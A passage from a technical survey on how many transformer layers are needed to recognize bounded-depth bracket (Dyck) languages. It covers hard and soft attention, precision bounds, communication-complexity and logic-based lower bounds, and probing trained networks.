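(s + 1)^(2^L) − 1

different vectors after L layers. For two symbols and three layers, this is 6,560, so 13 bits are enough to label every vector that can occur at any position in any string.

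Layer normalization causes no problems either. Yang and colleagues store "true" as the pair (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), so every vector has the same mean and variance. Normalization therefore changes every vector in the same way, and its rescaling parameters can undo the change.

### Exactly the star-free languages

Yang and colleagues prove that hard-attention transformers with strict masks and no position encodings recognize exactly the star-free languages. The theorem covers nonempty strings, and adding a start or end token extends it to the empty string. Dyck-(1,1) is star-free because it can be defined without repetition, as the set of strings that do not start with `)`, do not end with `(`, and contain neither `((` nor `))`. The language of even-length strings of a's is regular but not star-free, because a recognizer has to alternate between two states throughout the string.

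Dyck-(k,D) never requires such alternation. Suppose repeating a string u takes the automaton through a cycle of stacks and back to the first. The stack must return to its original height, so each u removes some number m of brackets and adds m. It adds the same brackets every time, so the second u removes the m brackets that the first added and puts the same ones back. The stack therefore stops changing after the first u, and the cycle has only one state. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the star-free languages are exactly those whose automata have no such cycle with more than one state.

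The proof of Yang and colleagues' theorem uses linear temporal logic, which describes strings with statements about earlier and later positions. Its main operator for the past is "since". The formula "A since B" is true at position i if B is true at some earlier position and A is true at every position in between. One attention head can compute this by attending to the nearest earlier position where A is false or B is true, and copying the value of B there.

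The translation also works in reverse. Take a head that attends to the nearest earlier position satisfying S and copies the value V, with default value E if there is none. Its output is true exactly when

((not S) since (S and V)) or (S was never true before, and E)

is true. Because only finitely many vectors can occur, Yang and colleagues can rewrite any network of this kind in terms of such heads, and so as a formula. Earlier results by Hans Kamp, Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert had already shown that linear temporal logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

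A 1980 theorem about the logic shows that "since" can replace every operator that refers to later positions if only the last position determines acceptance. Strict future masking with ties broken to the right is therefore enough for every star-free language, so a recognizer for Dyck-(k,D) does not need heads that attend to the right. The proof does not establish how many layers this one-sided version would need. The direction of the tie rule matters because a future-masked head that breaks ties to the left finds the first candidate instead of the latest.

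Adding position encodings lets the network recognize more languages. Sine and cosine encodings with rational frequencies repeat after a fixed number of positions, and they let the network recognize languages that depend on whether a position is odd or even. According to Yang and colleagues, networks with these encodings recognize exactly the regular languages in AC0.

### A precision bound that was wrong

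Yao and colleagues had stated in their Theorem 4.3 that no hard-attention network can recognize Dyck-(k,2), for any k, if its precision is fixed or grows more slowly than log n. They allowed any masks and position encodings. Their intuition was that a vector of fixed width with so few bits cannot give n positions different labels. This is true, but the Boolean program doesn't need every position to have a different label.

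The program recognizes Dyck-(1,2) with one-bit numbers, so it contradicts the theorem. Yang and colleagues point this out in a footnote and add that Binghui Peng, a co-author of the paper, told them in 2023 that the proof's central lemma is false.

Yao and colleagues' Lemma C.2 follows Hahn's method of fixing some input symbols to control where the attention heads attend, but its claim is stronger. Hahn lets each vector depend on a bounded number of unfixed symbols. Under Lemma C.2, after relatively few symbols are fixed, every vector leaving a layer depends only on the symbol at its own position. With precision below log n, the symbols fixed for all layers would make up at most 1 percent of the string.

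The head for `prev` is a counterexample. Its output at position i is the symbol at position i − 1, so the vector at i depends on that symbol unless it is planted. In a string of 1,000 symbols with 10 planted, 990 are free. Each free symbol except one in the last position influences the vector to its right, so at least 989 vectors depend on a free symbol other than their own. Removing this dependence would require planting symbols at every position except the last.

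The mistake appears to be in how the proof treats ties. For each query, it ranks all possible vectors by score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and plants the top-ranked one. This would work if only identical vectors could tie, since a head would copy the same content from any tied position. But for the `prev` head, `(` and `)` have the same score, so the proof might rank `(` first and plant a `(`, while the head would still copy whatever symbol is nearest.

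This example is not a counterexample to Hahn's weaker condition, because a vector that depends on its own symbol and its neighbour's still depends on only two symbols. However, the weaker condition does not rule out Dyck-(k,2).

Precision therefore has to grow with log n because the network stores i/n, not because the language requires it. Yang and colleagues argue that a network without masks does need an unlimited number of position labels. With finitely many, two positions in a long enough string share a label, and the network cannot distinguish which of them holds the `(` and which the `)`. They conclude that such a network could not even check that all opening brackets come before all closing ones.

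### When a position can attend to itself

Standard transformers use non-strict masks, which let each position attend to itself. Yang and colleagues prove that transformers with such masks, hard attention and no position encodings recognize only those star-free languages in which repeating a symbol immediately after itself never changes whether a string belongs to the language. Every Dyck language contains `()` but not `(()`, so these transformers cannot recognize any of them, whatever the limit on nesting depth.

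To see why, take two neighbouring positions that both hold `(`. They start with the same vector. Under future masking, the second position can attend to itself and to everything the first can attend to. Its vector is a copy of the first's, so the highest score is the same for both positions. If their shared vector has that score, breaking ties to the right makes each position copy from itself, with the same result. Otherwise both copy from the same earlier position. Breaking ties to the left or using past masking leads to the same outcome. The two vectors therefore stay equal through every layer, and the vectors at all other positions are the same as if there were only one `(`.

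With a strict mask, the first `(` in the string has nothing to attend to and the second has a `(` before it, so their vectors differ after one layer.

One bit of position information can replace the strict mask. If each position stores whether it is odd or even, the head at position i can attend to the latest position of opposite parity, which is i − 1. A start token does not help here, because the network would still treat `()` and `(()` alike after it.

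Under soft attention, a start token does help. Without one, and without position encodings, every position in an initial run of `(` averages over identical vectors and gets the same result. A generator for Dyck-(1,2) has to allow another opening bracket after `(` but not after `((`, which is impossible if it computes the same vector for both. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues made this argument in 2020, after finding that transformers without position encodings failed to learn the language. The cap on nesting makes the task harder in this respect, because Dyck-1 allows the same next symbols after both prefixes.

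If the string begins with a start token and all attention scores are equal, that token receives 1/2 of the weight after `(`, 1/3 after `((` and 1/4 after `(((`, so the network can tell the three prefixes apart. Yang and colleagues note that Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that a start token helped trained networks. They compare this to strict masking, which also lets the network distinguish repeated symbols.

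### How sharp soft attention has to be

Soft attention has no rule for tied scores. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (journal version, January 2026), Yang and colleagues work out how much a network must magnify its scores to compensate. Their constructions use non-strict masks, omit layer normalization and keep the same weights for all input lengths.

Suppose the hard head looks for the latest position that satisfies some condition. The soft head gives position j the score

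6n · (cⱼ + j/(2n))

where cⱼ is 1 if the condition holds at j and 0 otherwise. For n = 1,000, satisfying the condition adds 6,000 points, and each step to the right adds 3. The term for recency never exceeds 3,000 points, so it cannot outweigh the condition. If there is a candidate, the latest one receives at least 95 percent of the weight even when all earlier positions are candidates too.

The copied bit is then guaranteed to be less than 1/4 from its correct value, 0 or 1. The feed-forward network rounds values up to 1/4 to 0 and values of 3/4 or more to 1. The next layer starts from exact bits, so errors do not build up.

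With this method, soft attention can simulate any of the masked hard-attention networks above if its scores are multiplied by a factor proportional to n. The position encoding has to contain i/n and (−1)^i, whose sign gives the odd-or-even bit used to find the previous symbol. If the scores cannot be multiplied directly, the encoding can also include n so that the query supplies the factor. The soft version again needs position numbers whose precision grows with input length, whereas the hard-attention network needed only a fixed number of bits.

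A magnification factor that grows more slowly than n should not be enough. Hahn's bound limits the effect of one symbol to O(1/n), so some part of the network must magnify that effect by about n to produce a fixed difference between "yes" and "no". Yao and colleagues use a slightly larger factor, n·log(nD), for the matching design because rounding the attention weights requires much smaller errors than rounding the copied bit.

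A network with only future masking may not have access to n. In that case, Yang and colleagues use the term −1/j instead of j/(2n) to favour recent positions. Near position i, neighbouring values of this term differ by only about 1/i², so the factor has to grow like i². At position 1,000, the factor is 3 million instead of 6,000.

Averaging hard attention is more difficult to imitate, because its outputs can be fractions, which a feed-forward network cannot round to a few fixed values. The required factor depends on the gap γ between the highest score and the next different one. If the inputs stay bounded, a factor on the order of

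(1/γ) · log(n/γ)

makes the error as small as any chosen power of 1/n. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. For Dyck-k without a cap on nesting, Yang and colleagues rewrite Yao and colleagues' algorithm in a form whose gap is about 1/n³, which gives a factor of about n³·log n. At n = 1,000 this is roughly 7 billion, before the constant.

### Position from a start token

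Hayakawa and Sato's five-layer recognizer for Dyck-k, whose masks are not strict, computes positions from the start token instead of using an encoding. In its first layer, the start token has score a and every other visible symbol has score 0. After i symbols, the start token's share of the weight is

e^a / (e^a + i)

and the other symbols share the rest. Layer normalization turns these two shares into a unit vector with the angle arctan(i/e^a). For a = 0, the angle is 45° at position 1, 63.4° at position 2 and 71.6° at position 3, and it approaches 90° as i grows. Later layers use this vector to turn averages into depths, as the counting design does with 1/i.

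The angles at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about a millionth of a radian. With a fixed number of bits, neighbouring positions would eventually round to the same vector. Hayakawa and Sato avoid this by assuming infinite precision, so their construction needs no position encoding but still needs the precision that one would require.

Their layer count also depends on the number of heads. Each of their layers has only one head, but with two, a single layer could probably compute both d and d + 1. So a comparison with the three-layer counting recognizer doesn't show that leaving out position encodings adds exactly two layers.

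The tradeoff also involves width. Hayakawa and Sato compare their three-layer generator, which has width O(log k), with the two-layer generator from *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, which also works without position encodings but has width O(k²D²) and handles only bounded nesting. For k = 8 and D = 10, log₂ k is 3 and k²D² is 6,400, though the actual widths also depend on constants.

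Hayakawa and Sato's replacement for the start token works only if the first two symbols differ and some linear map gives all the symbol vectors different directions and the same length. The first condition reflects the repeated-symbol problem, since the first and second positions of `((` look the same when each position can attend to itself. For the nine-layer recognizer, the guaranteed success probability is 87.5 percent for k = 8 and zero for k = 1. The corresponding generator has seven layers and produces only strings whose first two symbols differ.

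### Soft attention with fixed precision

Soft attention with fixed precision and no position encodings cannot recognize brackets nested to depth 2, even with strict masks. This follows from *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026), which studies networks that combine global heads, which attend to all earlier positions, with local heads, which attend only to a window of the last few. Both kinds of head use strict future masking. The network may have any number of layers, includes layer normalization, and gives its answer at an end token.

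Li and Cotterell prove that, with a window of one symbol, these networks recognize exactly the languages definable in a logic with two operators. Global heads provide an operator that is true if a statement held at some earlier position, and local heads provide one that is true if it held at the position just before. This logic is weaker than the one with "since", because it cannot refer to the most recent position that satisfies a condition.

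It can define Dyck-(1,1), the language (ab)* with a for `(` and b for `)`. The star-free definition shows that checking the first symbol, the last symbol and all adjacent pairs is enough.

Dyck-(1,2) requires more. Suppose a valid prefix ends in a long series of `()` pairs. Whether an outer bracket is still open depends on which came last before the series, `((` or `))`. Both may have occurred many times, so knowing that each occurred somewhere does not help. The local heads reach back only a few symbols, with the range set by the number of layers, so a long enough series of pairs fills that range.

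Li and Cotterell express this as a forbidden pattern in the automaton. In Dyck-(1,2), reading `()` with zero or one bracket open returns the automaton to the state it started in, while `(` moves it from the first of these states to the second and `)` moves it back. No formula in the logic can define a language whose smallest automaton contains this pattern. The automaton for Dyck-(1,1) does not contain it, because reading `()` with one bracket already open leads to the reject state.

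Without suitable position information, larger windows make the networks weaker. A head that attends to the last two symbols cannot distinguish their order, while a head with a window of one identifies the previous symbol exactly. Stacking layers with a window of one extends their reach by one symbol per layer. Larger windows become as powerful as a window of one when the network has suitable position information, such as each position's remainder after division by the window size.

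The theorem does not cover the other soft-attention networks in this section, which use position encodings, scores that grow with n, or unlimited precision. It also does not cover hard attention, whose tie rule finds the most recent candidate even with one-bit numbers.

Li and Cotterell also trained networks without position encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best runs of networks that mixed global heads with local heads of window one recognized Dyck-(1,1) perfectly up to length 500. No network did so for Dyck-(1,2), although the mixed networks came closest.

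## Finding the smallest number of layers that can work

The matching recognizer has D + 1 layers and the counting recognizer has three. To show that a number of layers is the minimum, one has to prove that every network with fewer layers fails. Such a proof rules out one layer for nearly all types of attention. Whether two or more layers are enough depends on the type of attention and the position information, and in one setting the minimum is exactly D + 1.

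### One layer

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a one-layer soft-attention transformer can recognize Dyck-(2,2) on strings of length N only if

width × heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log₂ N))

where p is the precision in bits. For N = 100,000 and p = 16, the right-hand side is about 1,022.2, so a network with one head needs a width of at least 1,023. For a million symbols it needs about 9,300. Any fixed one-layer network therefore fails at some length, while the three-layer counting recognizer keeps the same width for all lengths. The theorem allows any position encoding, layer normalization and any function in place of the feed-forward network, as long as the attention uses p-bit numbers.

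The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold some of the input symbols. Both know the network's weights, and they want to work out its answer while exchanging as few bits as possible. Each vector that enters the first layer depends on only one symbol and its position, so Alice can compute the vectors at her positions and Bob can compute those at his. The answer comes from the last position. For each head, they take four steps:

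1. Whoever holds the last symbol sends its vector, so that both know the query.
2. Each computes the scores of their own positions. They exchange their highest scores and subtract the larger of the two from every score, which keeps the exponentials in the softmax between 0 and 1.
3. Each adds up the exponentials for their own positions and sends the sum, which takes p + log₂ N bits. From the total, both can compute the attention weights.
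4. Each adds up their own weighted values and sends the result. The two results add up to the head's output.

For width m and H heads, the paper bounds the total communication by 3m(p + log₂ N)H bits. The messages as printed can exceed this bound when p is above about 1.5 log₂ N, but they stay within it if only one of the two parties computes the final result. Applying the feed-forward network takes no further communication.

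The protocol works for any division of the string. Suppose Alice holds the odd positions and Bob the even ones. For `([])[]`, they hold:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | `(` | | `]` | | `[` | |
| Bob | | `[` | | `)` | | `]` |

In a valid string of Dyck-(2,2), the number of open brackets just before an odd position is always 0 or 2. If it is 0, the next symbol must open a bracket, and if it is 2, the depth limit forces the next symbol to close one. Alice's symbols therefore determine all of Bob's. If a closing bracket from Alice follows Bob's symbol, his symbol must be the matching opening bracket. If an opening bracket from Alice follows it, or the string ends there, his symbol must close the bracket that Alice opened most recently.

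Alice's first symbol can be either of the two opening brackets, and each of her other N/2 − 1 symbols can be any of the four brackets. Each choice of Alice's symbols has exactly one valid completion, so the number of valid strings of length N is 2 · 4^(N/2 − 1) = 2^(N − 1).

Suppose that two different valid strings led to the same messages. If Alice held her half of the first string and Bob held his half of the second, neither would see any difference, so they would exchange the same messages and accept. But the mixed string is invalid, because only one choice of Bob's symbols fits Alice's. Every valid string therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and 2^(N − 1) sequences take at least N − 1 bits. Complexity theorists call such a collection of strings a fooling set. Comparing N − 1 with the number of bits the protocol sends gives the theorem.

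The same reasoning covers other bounded Dyck languages. With one bracket type, each of Alice's later symbols has two options instead of four, so she and Bob need at least N/2 − 1 bits. For a depth limit D above 2, one can put D − 2 extra pairs of brackets around every string in the fooling set.

Hard attention is even more limited, because for each head Alice only has to send Bob the position and symbol of her best candidate, regardless of the network's width and precision. For N = 100,000, this takes fewer than 18 bits per head, so one hard-attention layer would need more than 5,000 heads to recognize Dyck-(2,2) at that length.

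Splitting the string in the middle would not give a useful bound, because Alice would only have to tell Bob which brackets are still open at that point, and at most two are.

### One and two layers in training

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained networks to recognize Dyck-(2,2) at lengths from 20 to 400. Half of the strings were valid. The researchers made the other half by changing the type or direction of up to a tenth of the brackets in valid strings. Each network trained on up to about 16 million examples.

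A one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect up to length 100 but performed worse on longer strings. Two-layer transformers of width 64 and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) with 64 memory units were nearly perfect up to length 400.

The theorem doesn't explain this difference. For N = 400 and p = 32, it only requires the product of width and heads to be at least 4, and the one-layer network was far above that. According to the paper, the bound does not apply at these lengths, and the results are evidence about how quickly the networks learn. A one-layer network of this size might still succeed with more training.

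### Why the argument stops at one layer

After the first layer, a vector can depend on both Alice's and Bob's symbols, so neither can compute their share of the second layer's sums. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that no protocol can solve this problem for all two-layer networks.

One example is the task of deciding whether the two halves of an N-bit string are equal. If Alice holds one half and Bob the other, they must exchange at least N/2 bits. But a two-layer transformer can do this task with width and precision O(log N). In the first layer, each position in the second half attends to the position N/2 places earlier and checks whether the bits agree. In the second layer, a head averages the disagreements, and the network outputs "equal" if the average is zero. Renumbering the position encodings gives an equally small network for any other way of splitting the string into two equal parts.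 So no protocol can compute the output of every two-layer network of this size with far fewer than N/2 bits, because Alice and Bob could then use it to compare their halves.

Other communication arguments apply to transformers with more layers. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a transformer with L layers needs an impractically large width to apply L + 1 functions in sequence, while a modest width is enough with L + 1 layers, according to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025). For bounded brackets, such an argument could at most show that two layers are too few, because the counting recognizer works with three.

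Two layers are enough for a single bracket type. The counting recognizer uses its second layer only to compare bracket types, so a recognizer for Dyck-(1,D) can omit that layer. For two or more types, this leaves open whether the minimum is two layers or three.

### More layers under hard attention

In their paper on masked hard attention, Yang and colleagues prove that adding a layer always lets networks without position encodings recognize more languages. For every L, there is a language that L + 1 layers can recognize and L layers cannot, however many heads each layer has. The main proof covers future masking with ties broken to the right, and an appendix covers other arrangements.

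The languages that separate the levels are called STAIR. A string of a's, b's and c's is in STAIR-m if it contains m a's in a row, ignoring any c's. For example, `bacaab` is in STAIR-3. A network can detect such runs one step per layer. The first layer marks each a whose nearest earlier symbol other than c is also an a. The second marks each a for which that earlier a was itself marked, and so on. The last layer checks whether any run is long enough. Kousha Etessami and Thomas Wilke proved in 2000 that a temporal formula for STAIR-m needs m nested "since" operators, and each layer provides only one level of nesting.

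STAIR contains no nested pairs, so this result does not show that Dyck-(k,D) needs more layers as D grows. Showing this requires a measure of complexity that increases with nesting depth.

### Nesting depth and quantifiers

One such measure is dot-depth, the number of levels of concatenation needed to define a star-free language. Level 0 contains the languages that are finite or have a finite complement. Level n + 1 contains all Boolean combinations of concatenations of languages from level n. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) informally describes dot-depth as a measure of the sequentiality a language requires. Knast and Brzozowski proved in *The dot-depth hierarchy of star-free languages is infinite* (1978) that there is no highest level.

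Pin (2016), in *The dot-depth hierarchy, 45 years later*, gives a sequence of languages that shows this. The first, D₀, contains only the empty string, and each later one is

Dₙ₊₁ = (a Dₙ b)*

where the star means any number of repetitions. The language Dₙ has dot-depth exactly n. If a is `(` and b is `)`, each step wraps strings from the previous language in one more pair of brackets and allows any number of the results side by side. This makes Dₙ the same language as Dyck-(1,n), so the dot-depth of Dyck-(1,D) is exactly D.

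Dot-depth also has a definition in logic. A formula about the positions in a string can start with alternating blocks of quantifiers, such as "there are positions x and y such that for all positions z". As *Dot-depth three, return of the J-class* (2024) explains, Wolfgang Thomas discovered that a language has dot-depth at most n exactly when a formula with at most n blocks can define it. These formulas can compare the order of positions, test their symbols, and refer directly to neighbouring positions and to the two ends of the string.

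Formulas that can use only order and symbols may need one more block. For instance, to state that y comes immediately after x, a formula must also state that no position lies between them. *Generic Results for Concatenation Hierarchies* (2017) notes that level n of the dot-depth hierarchy lies between levels n and n + 1 of this order-only hierarchy.

Thomas (1984), in *An application of the Ehrenfeucht-Fraisse game in formal language theory*, used a game to prove again that the dot-depth hierarchy is infinite. Two players are given two strings. In each round, the first player marks positions in one string, and the second player marks the same number in the other. The second player wins if, at the end, the marked positions have the same symbols in the same order in both strings. If the second player can always win a game of D rounds with at most n marks in each string, then no order-only formula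 with D blocks and at most n quantifiers can distinguish the two strings.

Thomas builds pairs of strings that become harder to distinguish as nesting increases. For some large n, let u₁ be `()` repeated 2ⁿ times, and let v₁ be two copies of u₁ with an extra `(` between them. The second player always wins a game with one round and n marks, because every sequence of n brackets can be found in both strings by skipping symbols.

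For the next level, let w₁ be two copies of u₁ with an extra `)` between them. Then u₂ is v₁w₁ repeated 2ⁿ times, and v₂ is two copies of u₂ with an extra `(` between them. The string u₂ is valid and has nesting depth 2, while v₂ has one opening bracket too many. The second player can win a two-round game on these two strings. Repeating this construction gives, for every D up to n, a valid string u_D of nesting depth D and an unbalanced string v_D that no order-only formula with D blocks and at most n quantifiers can distinguish.

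### Why hard attention needs D + 1 layers

Together, the results of Thomas and of Yang and colleagues imply a lower bound on the number of layers, though neither source states it as a theorem. The bound applies to hard attention without position encodings, with masks in either direction, any rule for ties and any fixed number of heads.

The first step is to show that each layer adds at most one block of quantifiers. We call a yes-or-no property of a position an m-block property if we can express it both with m blocks starting with "there are" and with m blocks starting with "for all". Whether a position holds a given symbol can be expressed without quantifiers, so it is a 1-block property.

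Suppose every bit that enters a layer is an m-block property. A head at position i finds the nearest earlier position j that meets some condition S, and copies a bit V from it. The copied bit is 1 if

there is a j < i with S(j) and V(j), and for all z between j and i, not S(z).

Since "not S(z)" is also an m-block property, we can write it with "for all" first, so that it merges with the "for all z" in front of it. This part then has m blocks, and "there is a j" adds one more. The condition for copying a 0 has the same form, with "not V(j)" instead of V(j). Negating that condition gives a second formula for copying a 1, this one starting with "for all", so the copied bit is an (m + 1)-block property. If no position meets S, the head uses a default value, and checking for this case adds no blocks.

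The feed-forward network adds no blocks either, because it combines finitely many bits. After L layers, every bit in the network, including the answer at the last position, is an (L + 1)-block property.

If a network with L layers recognizes Dyck-(1,D), the formula we obtain from it defines the language with L + 1 blocks. The language has dot-depth D, so L + 1 ≥ D. This gives L ≥ D − 1, so the number of layers must grow with D. We can use the strings u_D and v_D to improve this bound by one layer. The formulas we obtain from networks use only order and symbols, and D blocks are not enough for such formulas to define the language. Therefore L + 1 > D, which means L ≥ D.

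To rule out L = D as well, suppose a network with D layers recognizes Dyck-(1,D). It gives us a formula with D + 1 blocks that starts with "there are". We choose n large enough for all the quantifiers in this formula and consider a string of many copies of u_D. This string is valid and has nesting depth D, so the formula is true for it, and we can choose positions for the first block that make the rest of the formula true. The number of these positions is fixed, so with enough copies of u_D, at least one copy contains none of them. We replace that copy with v_D. The rest of the formula has only D blocks, so it stays true after the replacement, and so does the whole formula. The network therefore wrongly accepts a string with an unmatched `(`.

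The network therefore needs at least D + 1 layers. The matching design has D + 1 layers, so this is the exact minimum for hard attention with strict masks in both directions and no position encodings. It holds for any number of bracket types, since extra types cannot make the task easier. When D is 10, the minimum is 11 layers, however wide the network is.

The lower bound also holds for networks with only future masking, although D + 1 layers may not be enough for them.

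The number of quantifier blocks does not always determine the number of layers. STAIR-m needs m layers with future masking, but two blocks are enough to define it for every m. A string is in STAIR-m exactly when there are m positions that hold an a and, for all positions between the first and last of these, the symbol is not b.

### What position information and averaging change

The lower bound no longer holds if the network has position encodings, because the formulas would have to refer to those as well. A single bit that marks each position as odd or even saves one layer. For D = 2, it lets a hard-attention network use the pattern that made the language difficult for one layer:

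```
layer 1:
    an opening bracket at an odd position checks that
        the previous symbol, if any, is a closing bracket
    a closing bracket at an odd position checks that
        the previous symbol opens a bracket of its type
    a closing bracket at an even position checks its type against
        the latest opening bracket at an odd position

layer 2, at the last position:
    accept if no check failed and this position is even
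        and holds a closing bracket
```

In `([)]`, the symbol before the `)` at position 3 is `[`, so the second check fails. In `((()))`, positions 2 and 3 both hold opening brackets, so the first check fails. These two layers recognize Dyck-(k,2) for any number of bracket types, and one layer is not enough.

For larger D, the network can first run D − 2 rounds of the matching design. Each matched stretch has an even length, so the remaining brackets still alternate between odd and even positions. The two-layer check then finishes the task, so the network uses D layers instead of D + 1.

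If the encoding is i/n, the matching design still gives an upper bound of D + 1 layers. The block argument no longer gives a lower bound, because the network can now compute infinitely many different vectors. The Alice and Bob argument still applies and rules out one layer.

The bound does not apply to the counting recognizer either, whether it uses averaging or soft attention, because no order-only formula can count brackets without limit, no matter how many blocks it has.

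### Counting with nearly fixed precision

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang and colleagues prove a layer hierarchy for soft attention. Their networks use future masking and a start token but no position encodings. The networks round all numbers to a fixed precision except the sums inside attention, which grow with the length of the string. If they rounded those sums too, attention weights would become zero in long enough strings. The exact sums let the networks count, so they can recognize Dyck-(1,2), which Li and Cotterell's fixed-precision networks cannot.

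The paper shows that these networks are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP whose main operation counts the positions up to the current one that have some property. That property can itself be a comparison of other counts. The number of layers a network needs is the number of levels of counting in the program.

Each language that separates the levels consists of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The string `aabbba` has three blocks. A network with L layers can recognize the language with L + 2 blocks but not the one with L + 3. The proof that it cannot recognize L + 3 blocks removes one layer at a time, like Hahn's impossibility proof. It fixes the beginning and end of the string so that the lowest-level comparisons have the same results throughout the middle, then replaces those comparisons with conditions that require no counting. With only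 one level left, the program can compare total counts but cannot detect the order of the symbols in the middle.

Trained networks followed this prediction closely. On the language with four blocks, accuracy was 22 percent with one layer and 100 percent with two. With eight blocks, it was 75 percent with five layers and 95 percent with six, the predicted number. The match was weaker for the longest sequences. On the language with 12 blocks, ten layers should have been enough, but accuracy reached only 62 percent.

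Two is the smallest number of layers that can recognize Dyck-(1,D), whatever the value of D. The C-RASP program for Dyck-1 checks the same two conditions as the averaging network: the brackets balance at the end, and no prefix has more closing than opening brackets. Checking the second condition means counting prefixes by comparing other counts, so the program has two levels of counting. For Dyck-(1,D), it must also check that no prefix has more than D unclosed brackets, which it can do alongside the second condition without adding a level. One layer is too few because its answer depends only on the last symbol and the total number of each symbol. These are the same for `()()` and `)(()`, but only the first is correctly nested.

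With a third layer, we can extend the program to k bracket types. For each type and each depth h from 1 to D, the program counts the opening brackets that raise the depth to h and the closing brackets that lower it from h. If the closing count ever exceeds the opening count, a closing bracket has the wrong type. In `([)]`, the bracket `)` lowers the depth from 2 to 1, but no `(` has raised it to 2, so the program detects the error. The first level of counting computes the depth, the second computes the counts for each type and depth, and the third checks them in every prefix. The width of the network grows with kD, while the number of layers stays at three.

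In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP programs to estimate how many training examples a transformer needs. Their Dyck-1 example assumes at least seven layers, but seven is the number of operations in their program, not the minimum number of layers.

### Bounds for each setting

The table gives the bounds for recognizing Dyck-(k,D) when D is at least 2 and the same network must handle all lengths. An asterisk marks a bound that depends on a deduction in this section.

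| Setting | At least | At most | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, strict masks in both directions, no position encoding | D + 1* | D + 1 | none |
| Hard attention, strict future masking only, no position encoding | D + 1* | finite, but not worked out | upper bound missing |
| Hard attention, non-strict masks, no position encoding | impossible | impossible | none |
| Hard attention, strict masks, odd-even bit | 2* | D* | none for D = 2; otherwise 2 to D |
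| Hard attention, strict masks, i/n | 2* | D + 1 | 2 to D + 1 |
| Averaging hard attention, i/n, layer normalization, k = 1 | 2* | 2* | none |
| Averaging hard attention, i/n, layer normalization, k ≥ 2 | 2* | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Soft attention, fixed precision except for sums inside attention, k = 1 | 2 | 2* | none |
| Soft attention, fixed precision except for sums inside attention, k ≥ 2 | 2 | 3* | 2 or 3 |
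| Soft attention, fixed precision throughout, no position encoding | impossible | impossible | none |

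## Checking whether a trained transformer uses either method

Researchers set the weights of the matching and counting designs by hand. Training adjusts random initial weights to reduce errors on example strings, so it may produce one of these designs or another that gives the same answers. Because correct networks have the same outputs, telling them apart requires predictions about their internal vectors.

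### What each design predicts

Counting relies on a bracket's depth, the number of brackets open just after it. Matching relies on a pair's level, which is 1 for a pair with nothing inside and grows outwards. In `([()]())` the two give different groupings:

| Pair | Depth of its opening bracket | Level |
|---|---|---|
| the `()` inside the square brackets | 3 | 1 |
| the square brackets | 2 | 2 |
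| the `()` after the square brackets | 2 | 1 |
| the outer pair | 1 | 3 |

In a matching network reading `[()]()`, both `()` pairs have a matched bit of 1 after layer one, and the square brackets get theirs in layer two. In a counting network, `[` and the second `(` have the same depth code after layer one, and the first `(` has a different one.

Researchers can look for these quantities with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's vectors. A probe should find depth right after layer one if the network counts, whereas if it matches brackets, a probe should first be able to identify level-r pairs after layer r. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. A single averaging head makes depth available in almost any network, whether or not later layers use it.

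Changing a vector and watching the output is a stronger test. After a generator reads `([()]`, one bracket is open and the only legal closing bracket is `)`. Replacing the depth code at the last position with the code for depth 2 will make a counting network attend to the latest opening bracket with depth 2, which is `[`, and predict `]`, although that bracket has already closed. A matching network has no depth code at that position. Causing the same error there requires resetting the matched bit of `[` before the last round, which makes `[` the nearest unmatched bracket.

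A network's predictions on two prefixes can test for matching without an inspection of its internals. The first prefix is `[` followed by nine `()` pairs, and the second is `[` followed by nine `(` and then nine `)`. Both have 19 symbols and leave only `[` open, so `]` is the correct closing bracket in both. A matching generator with four layers can skip completed pairs only up to level 3, so it succeeds on the first prefix and fails on the second, where the completed pairs reach level 9. A counting network computes the same depth at the end of both prefixes, so it succeeds on both.

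The training experiments below all use future masking, so an opening bracket never receives information from its matching closing bracket. The matching design therefore cannot appear in its original form. A one-sided variant that resolves one level per layer might still appear, and testing with the two prefixes above would detect it.

### Early evidence for counting

The first sign of the counting design came from attention maps, which show how much weight each position gives to every other. According to Yao and colleagues, Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues found in 2020 that the second layer of two-layer transformers trained on Dyck languages often attended almost entirely to the most recent unclosed bracket, or to the start token. This is what the lookup head in the counting design does. The pattern became less regular as nesting got deeper. Yao and colleagues suggest this happened because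 the depth code is hard to learn when depth has no limit.

In 2021, Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8,10), using strings of up to 700 symbols for training and 701 to 1,400 for testing. The networks had one head per layer, a width of 30, and between one and ten layers. The researchers measured accuracy on closing brackets, because choosing the right one is the hard part of the task, and averaged it over three runs.

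With two or more layers, the networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths with all three position encodings. On the longer strings, only the networks that encoded each position as a single number stayed nearly perfect, and they did so even with ten layers. Learned encodings failed because training had never adjusted the vectors for positions after 700. Sine and cosine encodings also failed, because their values for those positions did not appear in training.

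The successful encoding is called i/n, but the experiments used i/6000 for every string. The network therefore never received the length of its input, and the largest value of the encoding rose only from about 0.12 in training to 0.23 in testing. The researchers also gave this number its own entry in the input vector, whereas they added the other two encodings to the symbol's vector. The experiment doesn't show which of these two differences mattered. On ordinary English text, a model using the single number did slightly worse than one using learned encodings, with a validation loss of 1.55 compared with 1.31.

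Yao and colleagues also compared a two-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM. On the longer test strings, they needed these widths:

| Accuracy on closing brackets | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 percent | 20 | 40 |
| above 95 percent | 30 | 50 |

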